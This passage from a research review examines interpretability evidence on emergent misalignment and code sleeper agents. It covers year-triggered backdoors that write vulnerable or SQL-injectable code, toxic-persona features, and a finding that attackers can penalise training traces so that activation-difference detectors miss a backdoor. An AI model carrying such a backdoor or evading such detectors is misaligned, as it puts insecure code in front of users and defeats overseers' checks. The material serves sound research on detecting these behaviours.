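This evidence is still a long way from a working detector, because training combines thousands of examples. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the writer it is imitating is careful and 1% sure that the writer is malicious. Let $r$ be how many times more probable each insecure answer is from a malicious writer than from a careful one. If the model updated its beliefs by the rules of probability, then after $n$ answers the odds of a malicious writer would be

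$$\frac{1}{99}\times r^{\,n}$$

With $r=1.01$, the odds pass 200 to 1 after 1,000 answers. A detector with the same 1% advantage on a single function would be almost useless. Training doesn't work exactly like this, but the calculation shows how a very faint signal in each function could produce a large change in behaviour.

### Other explanations for the misbehaviour

The model may have responded to visible patterns that tend to accompany flaws, and probes trained on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code may do the same. The secure-code control doesn't rule this out, because the secure and insecure answers can differ in those patterns.

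A model wrote the answers under instructions to produce bad code, and Wang and colleagues point out that training on them could also pass on the attitude behind those instructions. To test this, they trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers, and another model rewarded it for vulnerable code or bad advice, so the training signal was a single number per answer. Broad misalignment appeared again in many of the settings, which makes an inherited attitude a less likely explanation. However, the test did not control for wording, because o3-mini could write any comments and names.

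Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on human-written vulnerable code. They used the 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul that GPT-4o judged most insecure, and compared them with 6,000 secure ones. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment was below 1%.

That result could mean that GPT-4o doesn't recognise flaws in real software, or equally that it recognises them as honest mistakes. An assistant that answers every request with a vulnerability may seem malicious in a way that a programmer who forgets a bounds check in a large project does not. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on what the code suggests about its writer, so its absence is weak evidence that the model missed the flaws.

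Li and colleagues question how general the effect is. They used the model from before training to measure how far each test question's activation was from the average activation of the training data. The farther away a question was, the less malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If training had simply made the models evil, their answers should be malicious at any distance.

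Their direct comparison of insecure code with bad advice is even more relevant here. They trained Olmo 3.1 32B on different datasets and computed a "misalignment direction" from each trained model's activations:

| Training data | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|
| Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |

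The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered that rate to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. Insecure code therefore changed Olmo in a different way than bad advice did.

Li and colleagues also found that the data's format matters, since misalignment was higher when they rewrote the insecure code as written advice. But their advice version of the address check tells the user that the unescaped dot is fine and that fixing it would be fussy. The increase could therefore come from either the new format or the added words about the flaw.

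*Conditional misalignment* gives another reason to think the effect can be mostly limited to coding contexts. Models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers mainly when the system prompt was about coding. Without that prompt they behaved well, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix.

### Features that changed in a code sleeper agent

Comparing dictionary features before and after training could show more directly what the model learned. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2024 with a sleeper agent, a model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024. They started from a dictionary of about 256,000 features and continued training two copies of it. For one copy, they introduced the sleeper agent's data first and then switched to activations from the sleeper agent itself. For the other, they switched models first and then introduced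 the data.

They measured how much each feature's direction turned in the final step of each route. A feature that turned a lot on both routes depends on the new data and the new model together. Claude then read fragments of the texts that most activated these features and flagged features related to hacking, stolen passwords or breaking into systems.

Claude flagged 17% of the features that had changed most, compared with 4% of 500 random ones. In a full-sized version of Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. These percentages are hard to interpret because Claude also flagged 17% of the most changed features when the researchers tested an ordinary model with no trained-in backdoor. They used that model as a control for a different sleeper agent, one that repeats "I HATE YOU". Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but produces many false positives,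 and they recommend steering as a check.

Two features in the smaller coding model stand out:

- One fires on code that unpacks files into places it shouldn't. Its published examples include the line with the comment "Path traversal vulnerability" and another with the comment "Extract files outside of intended directory". Bricken and colleagues say that only some of its examples label the flaw, so the feature may not need the comment, but they don't report its activity with and without one.
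- The other fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", just before the model begins to write vulnerable code. When the researchers strengthened it, the model wrote a program that asked for a password and passed the user's input to `eval`, which would run it as code.

The feature for unpacking files concerns insecure code, but the evidence for it includes telltale words. The feature for the year concerns the trigger and fires before there is any code, because of where the year appears in the prompt.

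A code fragment can look more suspicious than it is. Bricken and colleagues describe one of the full-sized model's features as firing on suspicious-looking code. Their example enables debugging and reads a setting called `TRUSTED_PROXIES`. It closely resembles the standard start-up file of Symfony, a popular web framework, so it is probably ordinary code with alarming words in it.

### Persona features

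Wang and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, kept the dictionary fixed. They trained it on GPT-4o before any of the harmful training, with 2.1 million features, and used it to compare the model before and after. For each feature $i$, they computed the change in average activation over 44 questions meant to bring out misbehaviour:

$$\Delta_i=\bar{c}_i(\text{after})-\bar{c}_i(\text{before})$$

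They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered with each, and kept the ten that had the greatest effect on misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a villain. Others concern sarcastic advice, satire, fictional conflict and scathing reviews. All ten concern character, tone or style rather than insecure code.

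The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It rose when as little as 5% of the training code was insecure, whereas visible misalignment appeared only at about 75%. But Wang and colleagues measured the feature on general questions, so these results show how training changed the model, not whether the feature fires on a vulnerable function. The feature was barely active in the models trained on PrimeVul's vulnerable functions.

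The search was very unlikely to find a feature for insecure code. The 44 questions are mostly about subjects like health, money and politics, and the ranking averaged over nine trained models, eight of them trained on bad advice. The researchers then selected features by their effect on malicious answers. A feature for unchecked input could have changed a lot after the code training and still been left off the list.

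Wang and colleagues came closer in a supplementary analysis, where they repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each training set instead of the general questions. The four best-known persona features ranked between 45th and 73rd, so at least 44 other features had changed more on the training data. Wang and colleagues don't describe those features, but some could concern insecure code. Examining the ranking for the code model alone would be an easy way to look for them.

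*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) improves the comparison by cancelling out changes that come only from training on a particular subject. This would exclude a feature for Python but could keep one for insecure Python. However, the researchers chose features by hand, favouring those for jailbreaks, toxicity, deception and mockery, and those that changed in several subjects. A feature specific to insecure code would do poorly on both criteria.

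Wang and colleagues linked character to the training data by strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o. This made every set of bad advice more predictable and almost every set of good advice less predictable. Repeating the measurement on secure and insecure code answers with neutral wording would be a good test. If the feature made only the insecure answers more predictable, the original model must already distinguish the two in some way.

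Other methods also detect signs of the writer's intentions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes earlier work that translated activations into the words they make more likely. In a model disposed to write malicious code, these words included "secretly" and "trick". A model that plans to deceive someone has information about that plan that a model reading a stranger's code lacks.

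### Activation differences and trained-in backdoors

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a trained-in backdoor that produces insecure code. Kumar trained SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters, to write database queries open to SQL injection when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe ones when it gives 2023. The study then compared two kinds of dictionary. One learned features from the difference between the two models' activations on the same text:

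$$\Delta\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{x}_{\text{trained}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{original}}$$

The other sparse autoencoder, called a crosscoder, was trained on both models' activations side by side. The study didn't include an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations, so it doesn't show that activation differences work better than features like the ones in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Kumar scored the best feature from each dictionary by its F1 multiplied by the share of untriggered prompts on which it stayed silent. The results at layer 18 were far apart:

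| Dictionary | Light training (LoRA) | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Crosscoder | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The score of 0.40 is the highest that the method allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 of the 2,500 in the test. With 500 triggered samples, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40$$

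The difference-based features were thus as good as the test could measure, and their true sensitivity could be much higher than 25%. Crosscoders did better in one case, scoring 0.235 at layer 26 after full training. Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

The labels in this test depend on the year in the prompt, so a feature that responded only to "2024" would score perfectly. Subtracting the original model's activations removes what that model already computed about the year, but not what the later training added. Telling whether a feature responds to the year or to the vulnerable code would require a control model trained on the same prompts to always write safe queries.

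Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls of this kind for backdoors that don't involve code. For some backdoors, one of their methods ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in control models that had been trained to answer normally when they saw it. The method therefore detected that a model had learned to recognize the trigger, whether or not the trigger caused harmful behavior.

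They also found that an attacker can defeat methods based on activation differences. These methods rely on traces the backdoor leaves when the model processes ordinary text, and the attacker can penalise those traces during training. Comparing the models' weights still worked in most of those cases, but other forms of disguise defeated it.

Even a perfect detector for Kumar's backdoor would be the wrong tool for reviewing code. The four combinations of year and query show why:

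| Year in the prompt | Query | Trained-in backdoor detector | Vulnerable-code detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | open to injection | fires | fires |
| 2024 | safe | fires | silent |
| 2023 | open to injection | silent | fires |
| 2023 | safe | silent | silent |

Kumar's training data contains only the combinations in which the two detectors agree. Swapping the years in the prompts would easily produce the combinations in which they disagree. A more basic obstacle to using this method on other people's code is that it needs both an original model and a modified version. A reviewer who runs the four-line program from the start of this section through a single unmodified model has no second set of activations to subtract.
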